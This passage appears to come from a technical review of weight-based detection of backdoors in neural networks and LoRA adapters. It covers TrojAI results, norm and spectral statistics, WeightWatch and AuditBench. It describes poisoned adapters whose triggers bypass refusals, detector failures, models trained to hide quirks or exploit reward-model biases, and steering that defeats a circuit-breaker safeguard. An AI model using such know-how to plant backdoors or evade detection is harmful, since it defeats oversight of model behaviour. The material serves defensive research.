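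The statistics probably also did better on MNIST networks than Huster and colleagues' sorted weights. Pairs of a clean and a backdoored MNIST network make up one sixteenth of the pairs in the detection track. An AUROC of 0.87 on those pairs would have limited the overall score to 1 − 0.13/16, or about 0.992, even if every other pair were ordered correctly. The comparison is approximate because Huster and colleagues tested on held-out training networks, as the other labels were not public. Their normalisation removes each tensor's standard deviation, which Exness used. A weighted sum also cannot apply thresholds, as the boosted trees did when predicting accuracy.

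Training length may confound these near-perfect scores, because the organisers made the backdoored networks by training clean ones further. They took steps to keep the two groups similar, but their paper doesn't describe giving the clean networks the same amount of further training.

Yan and colleagues tested the statistics on 140 language models that classify sentiment. Their random forest correctly identified all the clean models and 69% of the backdoored ones. PICCOLO, a trigger inversion tool, correctly identified 96% of the clean models and 81% of the backdoored ones. In further tests, the random forest sometimes failed completely on backdoored models trained with different settings from the models in its training set.

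### The TrojAI rounds

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, has tested weight analysis more widely than any single competition. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the results. In each round, teams trained detectors on labelled networks and submitted them to a server, which ran them on hidden test networks.

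The table compares the AUROC scores of Huster and colleagues' unsorted method with those of its best rival on the leaderboard. The last column gives the scores for a pipeline of layer statistics from a team that included Michael Mahoney, co-author of the power-law studies. The pipeline passed features including moments, norms, stable rank and singular values to classifiers such as boosted trees.

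| Round | Task | Linear method | Best rival | Layer statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 | – |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The linear method matches or beats the best competing method in three of the six rounds and comes close in a fourth. Competitors generally adapted their methods to each round, while Huster and colleagues used the same one throughout. The layer statistics do nearly as well in rounds 14 and 15 and better in rounds 13 and 16, although Reese and colleagues don't specify whether those scores come from the hidden test networks.

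For the round 11 networks, the shape of each tensor's weight distribution was enough to detect most backdoors. A version of the linear method that sorted the weights without subtracting a reference model scored 0.98 with normalisation and 0.93 without it. Normalising gives every tensor a standard deviation of 1, so the overall size of the weights does not explain the method's success.

Some of the programme's teams trained networks to extract features from weights. One team, from the research institute SRI, built a network whose output stays the same when hidden units or layers change order. In round 12, on detectors of malicious PDF files, it scored 0.80 using raw weights. The team's simpler design, which used histograms of the weights and eigenvalues, scored 0.67, but the pipeline of layer statistics scored 0.99. The learned network also needed too much memory for the team to use it on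 larger models.

The histograms did poorly on round 11's image classifiers too, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.99 for the linear method. Reese and colleagues suggest that the histograms may have been too coarse and that ignoring the order of the layers may have been a mistake. The second explanation would fit the results on predicting accuracy, where statistics calculated over a whole network did worse than those calculated for each layer.

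### Where weight analysis failed

In round 13, the training and test networks differed in their triggers and in other ways. All seven versions of the linear method scored between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. Only one technique on the leaderboard scored above 0.8, and it used a form of trigger inversion.

A change of trigger does not always cause such a failure. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST with two kinds of trigger, then fitted their classifier to networks with one kind and tested it on networks with the other. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. However, the networks otherwise came from the same training process, so this was a much milder test than round 13.

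AUROC also does not measure whether a detector's probabilities are accurate. Cross-entropy does, and lower is better. Always answering 50% scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The linear method did worse than that in round 13, scoring 1.14. In round 16 it ranked the networks fairly well, but its cross-entropy of 0.69 was about the same as always answering 50%. Someone using it to decide whether to trust a single network would first need to recalibrate it.

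The layer statistics also became less accurate as networks grew, at least for one dataset and type of trigger. A larger network has more spare capacity, so many small changes can add up to a backdoor without leaving an obvious trace. Reese and colleagues warn that other factors may contribute, because a larger network also gives more features, which require more training examples, and some architectures may show backdoors more clearly. Across the whole programme, they found weight analysis fast and effective for small models with good reference sets, but much weaker for large, complex ones. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, though they consider backdoor detection in large language models an unsolved problem for any method.

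The linear method can also fail when there are too few labelled networks, since it generally needs about 50 for each architecture. Round 9 had 210 training networks divided among nine combinations of task and architecture, or about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Training on some of the test networks as well raised the average AUROC on the rest to 0.77. Some later TrojAI rounds provided only one clean and one backdoored network, to encourage more general detectors. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that the linear method and detectors for fine-tuning adapters both depend on labelled examples, and instead gives a language model a one-page summary of the weight changes.

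### Whether a thousand selected weights is simple

The final classifier in the linear method has only 1,001 learned numbers, far fewer than a typical meta-model. But the method also learns from the labels when it uses them to choose the 1,000 weights from what may be tens or hundreds of millions.

The search can overfit badly when there are few training networks. Suppose there are 12 clean and 12 backdoored networks, each with ten million weights, and none of the weights is related to the backdoors. The chance that a given weight separates the groups perfectly is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose 12 networks out of 24, or 2 in 2,704,156, so about seven of the ten million weights would do so by chance. With 25 networks in each group, the expected number falls to less than one millionth. This is probably part of why the method works poorly with 23 training networks but well with 50.

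Whether the method counts as a weight statistic depends mainly on sorting. The sorted version computes quantiles with a fixed formula and learns only which ones to use and how to combine them. Unterthiner and colleagues did much the same with 56 statistics.

The unsorted version also uses the positions of weights within a tensor, so its scores of 0.99 in round 11 and 0.97 in round 15 show that a linear classifier can be enough, but not that the distribution of weights alone is enough. In round 15, adding sorting while keeping the other steps lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.81, so positions evidently mattered there.

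The unsorted version is still a useful baseline for a meta-model because it takes little compute to train and cannot model interactions between weights. If a deep meta-model only matches it, there is no evidence that the deep model's extra layers help.

### Formulas that need no labelled networks

Some detectors do not search for features. Reese and colleagues describe one that uses only the final layer of a classifier, where each row of the weight matrix produces the score for one class. If a trigger sends every input to the same class, a much wider range of features has to lead to that class than to the others. When the layer's inputs cannot be negative, as after a ReLU, the row for that class therefore tends to have unusually large positive weights.

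The detector adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which checks for a single outlier:

Q = (distance from the suspect value to its nearest neighbour) / (range of all the values)

If the row sums for five classes are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.3, Q is 2.0/2.3, or 0.87. If the last sum is 1.4 instead, Q is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Reordering the hidden units doesn't affect the result, because it only moves weights within each row. How much row sums naturally vary depends on the architecture and dataset. Labelled networks can help set a better threshold, but the test can work without them. It is designed for triggers that affect inputs of every class.

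A fixed formula can sometimes identify part of the trigger too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) introduces a statistic that ranks every token in a fine-tuned language model's vocabulary without running the model or using labelled examples. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. The statistic failed on eight models trained with a penalty designed to defeat it. In each, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places in the weights that the method covers, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere.

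## Finding backdoors in fine-tuning adapters

People who fine-tune a large language model often publish only an adapter, a small set of weight changes that others can download and add to the original model. An attacker can publish a backdoored adapter. An adapter is already a difference from a base model, so detectors can skip the subtraction step that Huster and colleagues used on whole networks. Three studies from 2026 report perfect or nearly perfect detection using fixed statistics of these weight changes. It is less clear whether the statistics respond to the backdoors themselves or to other differences in how people trained the adapters.

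### Low-rank weight changes

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It keeps a weight matrix W of the base model fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + ΔW, with ΔW = BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The adapter's rank, r, is usually far smaller than d or k. When W is 4,096 × 4,096 and r is 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, compared with about 16.8 million in W.

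ΔW has at most r nonzero singular values. For example, if r is 1, B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 1), then ΔW is [[3, 1], [6, 2]]. Its only nonzero singular value is √50, or about 7.1, which is also its Frobenius norm. Multiplying B by ten and dividing A by ten can change statistics computed from A or B alone, but it leaves ΔW and its statistics unchanged.

### Why the norm follows the training recipe

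Training normally starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the norm of ΔW starts at zero. With plain gradient descent, the first step gives

ΔW = −η·G·AᵀA

where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to ΔW. The norm is therefore proportional to the learning rate after one step, and later steps add to it as long as they push in similar directions.

The norm also depends on how much the training data differ from what the base model already predicts, because this affects G. The error that drives the gradient is 0.01 if the base model gives the correct next word a probability of 99%, and 0.9 if it gives the word a probability of 10%.

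Most people train adapters with Adam or a variant of it, which moves each entry by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. If the learning rate falls linearly from 0.0002 to zero over 200 steps, each entry of B can move by about 0.02 in total. Doubling the number of steps doubles this limit. Entries get closer to the limit when the task is unfamiliar, because successive steps tend to move them in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

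Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) measured one of these effects directly in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one to six images, keeping every other setting fixed. Adapters trained on fewer images had larger norms, which the researchers attribute to faster overfitting.

They then predicted the number of training images by comparing each layer's norm with those of adapters whose training sets they knew, and taking a majority vote over the layers. The norms alone gave the right answer for 65% of adapters when the options were 1 to 6 images, 85% with six options between 1 and 50, and 87% with five options between 1 and 1,000. Using all the singular values raised these figures to 69%, 86% and 92%. None of these adapters was malicious, so a difference in norm between two adapters may only mean that their training sets differed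 in size.

### A norm statistic for Qwen adapters

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters for the language model Qwen 2.5 1.5B to label prompts as benign or as attempts to hijack a model. Lelle trained four clean adapters, each with a different random seed, and thirty backdoored ones, using three seeds and ten levels of poisoning. The poisoned training sets added 15 to 24 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones.

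Each adapter changes 196 matrices, seven in each of the model's 28 layers: four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part, or MLP. For each ΔW, Lelle computed the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of entries, two measures of how evenly the singular values are spread, and the logarithm of the ratio between the norms of B and A. Combining these across matrices, for example by taking means or standard deviations, gave 19 candidate statistics per adapter.

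The table gives the AUROC of some of them, with later results for two other base models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B.

| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the norms | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Mean norm, MLP | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Ratio of attention to MLP norms | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.778 |
| Mean norm, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
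| Mean norm, attention | 0.900 | 0.605 | 1.000 |
| Mean spectral entropy, MLP | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Clean and backdoored adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 | 3 and 3 |

On Qwen 1.5B, only the standard deviation of the norms separated the two groups perfectly. The next two statistics ordered one of the 120 pairs incorrectly. Measures of how much a few singular values dominate did little better than guessing, at 0.52 to 0.64.

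Luck is an unlikely explanation for this result, even though trying 19 statistics raises the risk of a lucky one. If the adapters were independent and a statistic were unrelated to poisoning, the four clean adapters would all fall at one end of the ranking about once in 23,000 times. The chance of this happening for at least one of 19 such statistics is below one in a thousand.

The training settings also do not explain why poisoning raised the norm. All 34 adapters had the same rank, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The backdoored ones had 3% to 4% more training examples, but Salama and colleagues' results suggest that more data would lower the norm.

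However, the margin is very small. In units of 10⁻⁴, the standard deviation of the norms ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 for clean adapters, and the lowest value for a backdoored adapter was 1.062. If every norm in an adapter rose by 1%, the standard deviation would also rise by 1%. That would take the average clean adapter from 1.043 to 1.053, just above Lelle's threshold of 1.052, the highest clean value.

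A harmless adapter trained for longer could therefore easily cross the threshold. Lelle did not test this, and notes that training duration and optimiser settings, among other things, did not vary between the clean adapters.

A separate experiment varied the rank, with three clean and three backdoored adapters at each of ranks 8 and 32. The statistic again separated the groups perfectly within each rank. But the threshold from rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Adapter files normally record the rank, so a user could choose a suitable threshold, but they may not record the learning rate or the number of steps.

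### Backdoors that failed to form

Lelle also trained one adapter each with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples. The trigger worked on at most 2% of the test prompts, no more often than with a clean adapter. Even so, the standard deviations of their norms were 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the maximum for clean adapters. The last two were also higher than the average of 1.079 for adapters with 15 poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked some of the time.

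The statistic therefore seems to respond to poisoned training data whether or not a backdoor forms. This may be because the poisoned examples contradict the ordinary ones, so the adapter has to change more to fit both. A harmless dataset with a few labelling mistakes might have the same effect, but Lelle did not test one.

The size of the change is also a poor guide to which matrices the backdoor uses. Norms grew most in the MLP's gate matrices, by 2.9% on average, compared with 1.9% in its down-projection matrices. Lelle then replaced the outputs of one type of matrix in one backdoored adapter with those of a clean adapter, four layers at a time. In the most affected layers, replacing the gate outputs cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 10%, and replacing the down-projection outputs cut it to 3%.

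Lelle's behavioural detector runs the model instead. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often the model calls the prompts benign. Its two scores are the average rate over all phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. The five-example adapter, whose backdoor had failed, scored about the same as a clean one.

On the 34 main adapters, both scores perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones when the list included phrases similar to the trigger, even without the trigger itself. With no similar phrases, the AUROC fell to 0.93 for the average and 0.91 for the gap. At thresholds that flagged no clean adapter, the average flagged 26 of the 30 backdoored adapters and the gap flagged 25. The norm statistic flagged all those they missed.

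The norm statistic did not carry over to Qwen 7B, where the random seed affected it more than poisoning did. In units of 10⁻⁵, it was between 5.73 and 6.00 for adapters from one seed and between 6.23 and 6.42 for those from another, whatever the number of poisoned examples. Some of the 7B adapters had only weak backdoors, but the statistic also failed when the backdoors were strong. With 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 96% of the time on average, and the statistic ranged from 5.80 to 6.36, almost the same as the clean range of 5.78 to 6.32.

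On Llama 1B, four of the 19 statistics separated the groups perfectly, but this is weak evidence because each group had only three adapters. An unrelated statistic would separate groups this small one time in ten, so about two of the 19 should do so by chance.

Using its threshold from Qwen 1.5B, the behavioural detector correctly classified all seven Qwen 7B adapters and all four Llama adapters, though each set included only one clean adapter. Its results depend on the choice of phrases. Three Qwen 1.5B adapters had a different trigger, and no phrase on the list was similar to it. For these adapters, the gap score was useless and the average clearly flagged only two.

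### Spectral statistics on Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, relied more on the shape of the spectrum. They took the four attention matrices of layer 21 and computed five statistics of each ΔW:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum of all of them
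- the entropy of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries

A logistic regression then combined the 20 numbers. It was fitted separately for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each family, and tested on 50 more of each kind. It separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly in all three families. An earlier version from February 2026, which covered only Llama, added the four matrices together and computed the five statistics once. It classified 97 of 100 test adapters correctly, so keeping the matrices separate probably helped.

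The Frobenius norm was the weakest of the five statistics on its own, scoring between 0.57 and 0.61. In the February version, kurtosis and the share of the largest singular value had by far the most weight. Lelle found the reverse, with norms working best and concentrated spectra being little help.

The clean adapters may account for much of the difference. Lelle's clean adapters all learned one task from the same data, so their norms hardly varied. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained their clean Llama adapters on eight datasets, covering tasks from school mathematics to programming. Norms probably vary enough between such tasks to hide the small increase from a backdoor. Adapters in a public repository are probably at least as varied.

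The weak result for the norm also rules out a difference in the overall size of the updates as the explanation for the perfect separation, but other differences in training might explain it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not report matching the clean and backdoored adapters for dataset size, number of steps or learning rate, and they do not test harmless adapters trained for longer. Salama and colleagues could infer dataset size slightly better from the singular values than from norms, so spectral statistics can also reflect training settings.

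Some evidence suggests that the spectrum reflects the backdoor itself. Many of the backdoors made the model output a word such as "HACKED". Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the largest singular direction of one attention matrix in the Llama adapters and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. Tokens related to the backdoor's output never appeared in the lists for clean adapters. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the first related token appeared at position 4.75 on average (counting lists without one as 21), which training length alone would not produce.

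With 3% poisoning, the average position was 9.59. With 1%, it was 20.35, which means the word was nearly always absent. Any success on the most lightly poisoned adapters must therefore depend mostly on other signs, which could include differences in training.

### Detecting unseen attacks

That study fitted and tested its detector on adapters with the same two kinds of trigger, a rare word or a particular context, so the detector's perfect scores apply only to attacks that use those kinds of trigger.

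*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) had already released PADBench, a much larger collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. The training data for both kinds came from the same task datasets, with 5% of the examples poisoned for the backdoored adapters. The paper's detector, also called PEFTGuard, is a learned tool that feeds the full ΔW of two attention matrices in every layer to a convolutional network. It was at least 98% accurate in the main tests on known attacks.

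Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) used this collection in *Z-PEFT* to compare known and unseen attacks. Their own detector, Z-PEFT, also uses fixed statistics and logistic regression but keeps much more detail. It splits each attention matrix into its heads, the parts that operate in parallel, and computes 16 numbers for each head, including the eight largest singular values, the stable rank and the entropy. For Llama-2-7B, this adds up to about 49,000 features.

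They first trained each detector on a single attack on AG News, a news classification task. Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard both had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on new adapters with the same attack. On the other attacks, their average AUROC fell to 0.872 for Z-PEFT and 0.815 for PEFTGuard. At 0.872, Z-PEFT scores the clean adapter as more suspicious in about one in eight pairs of a clean and a backdoored adapter. Its lowest AUROC was 0.601.

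They then trained on three attacks and tested on the fourth. The table gives the AUROC for each held-out attack, with the February statistics in the last column.

| Unseen attack | Trigger | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | February statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLE | A rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | A sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
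| StyleBkd | A biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

The statistics in Z-PEFT therefore transfer better than the learned tool. Part of the margin in this table may come from a 24-hour limit on training, which stopped PEFTGuard after almost three passes through its data. Z-PEFT finished in 31 minutes. In the single-attack tests, Z-PEFT scored higher on eight of the twelve combinations.

The February statistics also failed on known attacks, so novelty was not the main reason for the low scores in the last column. When the training and test adapters had the same attack, the statistics scored 0.45 for RIPPLE, 0.41 for Syntactic and 0.64 for StyleBkd. They may have failed because the method reads only layer 21, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose for another model, and because PADBench provides only two of the four attention matrices. Pitzalis and colleagues tested the version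 with five statistics, so it is unclear how the later version with 20, which had perfect scores, would have done.

### Changes in rank and adapter method

Z-PEFT also reached an AUROC of 0.9986 on a mixture of datasets, attacks, ranks and adapter methods when the test adapters came from configurations it had trained on. But when Pitzalis and colleagues left an attack called Alpaca out of the training set, Z-PEFT's score on that attack was only 0.635, even though the training set included another attack on the same dataset.

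Changing the adapter method caused the worst failure. Z-PEFT scored at least 0.992 on each of four methods it had not trained on, including ordinary LoRA, but only 0.263 on a fifth, AdaLoRA. It scored the clean AdaLoRA adapter higher than the backdoored one in almost three quarters of pairs. AdaLoRA adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, which changes the spectrum. When the training set included AdaLoRA adapters, Z-PEFT separated the clean and backdoored ones perfectly. AdaLoRA adapters therefore carry a usable signal, but Z-PEFT has to be trained on them to use it.

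AUROC was at least 0.96 on every rank left out of training, but this score only compares adapters of the same rank, so it doesn't show whether one threshold would work across ranks. Lelle's norm statistic also separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly within each rank, even though its threshold failed between ranks. Pitzalis and colleagues set their threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, and acknowledge that real use would require another way to choose it.

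Z-PEFT's decisions depended less on norms than on measures of the spectrum's shape, so longer training might affect Z-PEFT less than it would affect Lelle's statistic. Pitzalis and colleagues did not vary the number of training steps or the learning rate of clean adapters to test this. None of the three 2026 studies measured how often its detector flags harmless adapters trained for longer.

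## Working out what fine-tuning taught a model from the change in its weights

The detectors for backdoored adapters give a yes-or-no answer. Someone auditing a fine-tuned model usually also needs a description of the behaviours, knowledge and refusals that fine-tuning added. The developer may not have released the training data, and the new behaviour may appear only on rare inputs. But anyone with both models can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and study the difference, ΔW.

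The norm of ΔW measures how much fine-tuning changed the model, but not what it changed. The singular vectors of ΔW add information about the direction of the change, and are also computed with a fixed formula. The learned alternative is to train the model to describe its own change in words.

### Singular vectors of the weight difference

Each singular value σ of a matrix comes with two vectors of length 1. The right singular vector, v, is a direction in the layer's input, and the left singular vector, u, is a direction in its output. Singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of components, starting with the largest singular value:

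ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input activation a, fine-tuning therefore changes the layer's output by

ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each component pushes the output along u in proportion to how far the input points along v. The top singular vectors are the ones with the largest singular values.

The weight difference [[3, 1], [6, 2]] has only one component, with σ = 7.07, v = (0.95, 0.32) and u = (0.45, 0.89). The output for the input (3, 1), which points along v, changes by (10, 20), while the output for (1, −3), which is at right angles to v, does not change. The change is a multiple of (1, 2) for every input.

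Different pairs of adapter matrices B and A can have the same product ΔW. *W2T* (2026) points out that these pairs then give the same singular value decomposition, apart from the signs of the vectors and ties between singular values. It also shows how to compute the decomposition from B and A through a small matrix, which is 16 × 16 for a rank-16 adapter even if ΔW is 4,096 × 4,096.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) offer an intuition for why a top component might match a learned behaviour. When gradient descent trains a layer on a single input a, every step adds some output vector times aᵀ to the weights. The steps add up to a rank-one matrix whose right singular vector points along a. A trigger phrase that produces similar activations each time could build up a strong component in the same way. Real training data mix many inputs, so the argument does not guarantee that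 components will match behaviours.

### Monitoring a model along its singular vectors

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses two matrices from each layer, the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection. These produce the outputs that attention and the MLP add to the model's running activations. The method takes the top 20 left singular vectors of each matrix's weight difference, which gives 40 per layer, or 1,280 for a 32-layer model. In practice it leaves out the last three layers because this made the results more stable.

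WeightWatch then runs the model on ordinary conversations and compares each token's activation a with each vector u, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, u) = a·u / (‖a‖·‖u‖)

WeightWatch records the lowest and highest cosine between each vector and the activations from ordinary conversations. It flags a new conversation if any token's activation has a cosine outside any of these ranges. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with the vector (1, 0). If ordinary conversations had produced cosines from −0.2 to 0.5 with that vector, WeightWatch would flag the conversation containing this activation.

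The false-positive rate falls as the method processes more conversations. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given vector and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t vectors, the rate is at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 vectors and 50,000 conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 conversations from two public datasets, holding out a tenth to measure false positives. They tested models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The table gives the share of triggered conversations that WeightWatch flagged by the end of the model's reply.

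| Fine-tuning method | Trigger | Flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of several words | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A line giving the year as 2024 | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Discussion of OpenAI | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One word | 98.6% | 0.97% |
| All weights | Two words together | 56.4% | 1.04% |
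| All weights | Either of two words | 72.6% | 1.04% |
| Poisoned human feedback | A fixed string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The weakest LoRA result came from a model whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan suspected that these words were too common in the ordinary conversations, so they trained another model with rarer words. With the new model, WeightWatch flagged 53% of prompts before the model replied, up from 27%. The share flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words explain few of the prompts still missed at that point.

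The averages for models with all weights trained include checkpoints from steps 100 and 200, before the backdoors took hold at around step 250. Counting only the later checkpoints raises the two lowest averages from 56% to 72% and from 73% to 80%. Individual later checkpoints still ranged from 17% to 100%.

The study also tested replacing the many directions with a single number, the norm of the change in activations between the base and fine-tuned models. On five models trained with poisoned human feedback, at a false-positive rate of at most 2%, WeightWatch flagged between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts. The norm flagged 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20%. It failed on three of the models because their safety training also changed the activations, so harmful prompts without the trigger often had larger norms than those with it. Separate directions can distinguish the trigger's effect from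 that of safety training. The comparison somewhat favoured WeightWatch, which examined many layers and every token, while the norm came from one layer and one token.

WeightWatch was much less reliable when it did not subtract the base model's weights. Using singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights, it still caught every trigger in two of the five models. In the other three it caught 7%, 43% and 45% of triggers, even with false-positive rates of about 10%.

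### Unlearned knowledge and other traces of training

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to "unlearn" a topic, so that it no longer answers questions about that topic. WeightWatch flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model that had unlearned the books, and 95% of harmful requests to a model trained with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's activations on harmful content. The rate was only 36% for Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. False-positive rates were below 2% for all three models.

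The singular vectors can also be used to change a model's behaviour. When an activation falls outside the normal range along u, WeightWatch can remove the part that points along u:

a′ = a − (a·u)u

The table shows what this did to Zephyr-RMU's test scores, in percent.

| Test | Original model | Unlearned model | Steered, full ranges | Steered, narrower ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 39.7 | 56.2 |
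| Cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 31.4 | 34.3 |
| General knowledge | 58.1 | 57.1 | 56.5 | 57.0 |

With the narrower ranges, steering restored 77% of the points lost in biology and 39% of those lost in cybersecurity. These recoveries roughly matched an earlier result that used labelled examples to find the direction. Achieving them required much looser flagging, with a false-positive rate of 8.5%.

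Steering also worked on the circuit-breaker model. Combined with a compliant opening phrase, it raised the success rate of harmful requests to 82%, compared with 0% for the phrase alone and 9.6% for the best earlier attack. The Harry Potter model was harder to restore. After steering, it placed a character in the right series but named R. L. Stine as the author. Its training had apparently replaced the facts with false information, and removing a direction did not undo that.

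A vector is a list of numbers, so someone has to work out what it represents. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and read those with the most extreme cosines. For OLMo, 1.6% of these conversations mentioned the image generator Midjourney, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations. OLMo's published training data do include requests for Midjourney prompts. This method can only reveal behaviours that occur in the conversations, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody had typed.

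Another approach lists the words that a vector makes the model more likely to produce. Such lists revealed some backdoors in adapters, but they must be compared with lists from other adapters. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) read the top singular vectors of adapters this way, including some trained on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Most of the game's command words ranked first somewhere in every adapter, so a high rank did not show what a particular adapter had learned.

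### Cutting the difference down to rank one

A 2026 experiment used the top component to make models reveal their own hidden behaviour. The models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 language models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and was further trained not to admit to it. Some models learned the behaviour from synthetic documents that describe it, and others from chat transcripts that demonstrate it.

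All 56 models use LoRA adapters. The researchers replaced every weight change ΔW with its first singular component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. This keeps a fraction of the squared Frobenius norm equal to 1 divided by the stable rank.

In the adapter the researchers examined most closely, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2, so keeping only the first component of these matrices preserved at least half of their squared norm. The researchers hoped that the first component held the hidden behaviour and that the weaker ones held the training against confessing to it.

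They then asked each cut-down model 15 general questions about its quirks and gave the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A model counted as solved if any guess was right. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% for those trained on transcripts, close to the benchmark's baseline.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the gap. First, documents describe the behaviour in words, which may teach the model to talk about it. Before being trained not to confess, models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those trained on transcripts. Perfectly removing the later training would only restore the earlier models, so those trained on transcripts would still rarely confess. Second, adapters trained on transcripts had higher stable ranks, so the behaviour and its concealment may be mixed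 across several components.

The first explanation has stronger support because confession rates differ so much. The second depends on the untested idea that the first component holds the behaviour. Cutting the rank also reduces the adapter's norm, which might weaken concealment whichever components are kept. Scaling the full adapter down to the same norm would test this.

Rank one was not enough for a model trained to exploit 52 biases in a reward model, which scores answers during training. With ten guesses at each rank, GPT-5 identified none of the biases at rank one, three at rank two and three at rank three. It mentioned reward models only at rank three.

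The method may also work poorly when fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) measured the weight changes from this kind of fine-tuning in a three-billion-parameter model. The top 128 components held only 42.5% of the squared norm, so a single component would hold far less.

### Comparing the change with a known direction

An auditor who already knows which trait to look for can use the whole weight difference as a direction. One group of researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's to get a reference direction w. They then computed the cosine similarity between w and the weight difference of another fine-tuned model.

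They applied this to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. With a few exceptions, cosine similarity with an "evil" direction separated the models fine-tuned on such data from the controls. The method needed no examples of a model misbehaving.

Unlike a norm, the cosine does not change when training moves the weights further in the same direction. If w is (1, 0), the differences (2, 1) and (4, 2) both have a cosine of 0.89 with w, though the second has twice the norm. This removes one effect of training length, but a longer run may also change the direction of the difference. The cosine is still a single number for one trait chosen in advance. The researchers call the method crude and say it would miss misalignment that arises only from a model's reasoning as it works.

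### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning, or DIT. It differs from tools that feed weights to a language model as input, because the model runs with the weight difference already applied. Training has three steps:

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of a base model, each to favour a different known topic.
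2. Add the same second adapter, A, to every copy and ask, "What topic have you been trained on?"
3. Train only A, so that each copy becomes more likely to name its own topic.

The loss is the average over the copies Mᵢ of

−log P(correct answer yᵢ | question, Mᵢ + A)

The finished adapter can then be added to a new fine-tuned model with the same base.

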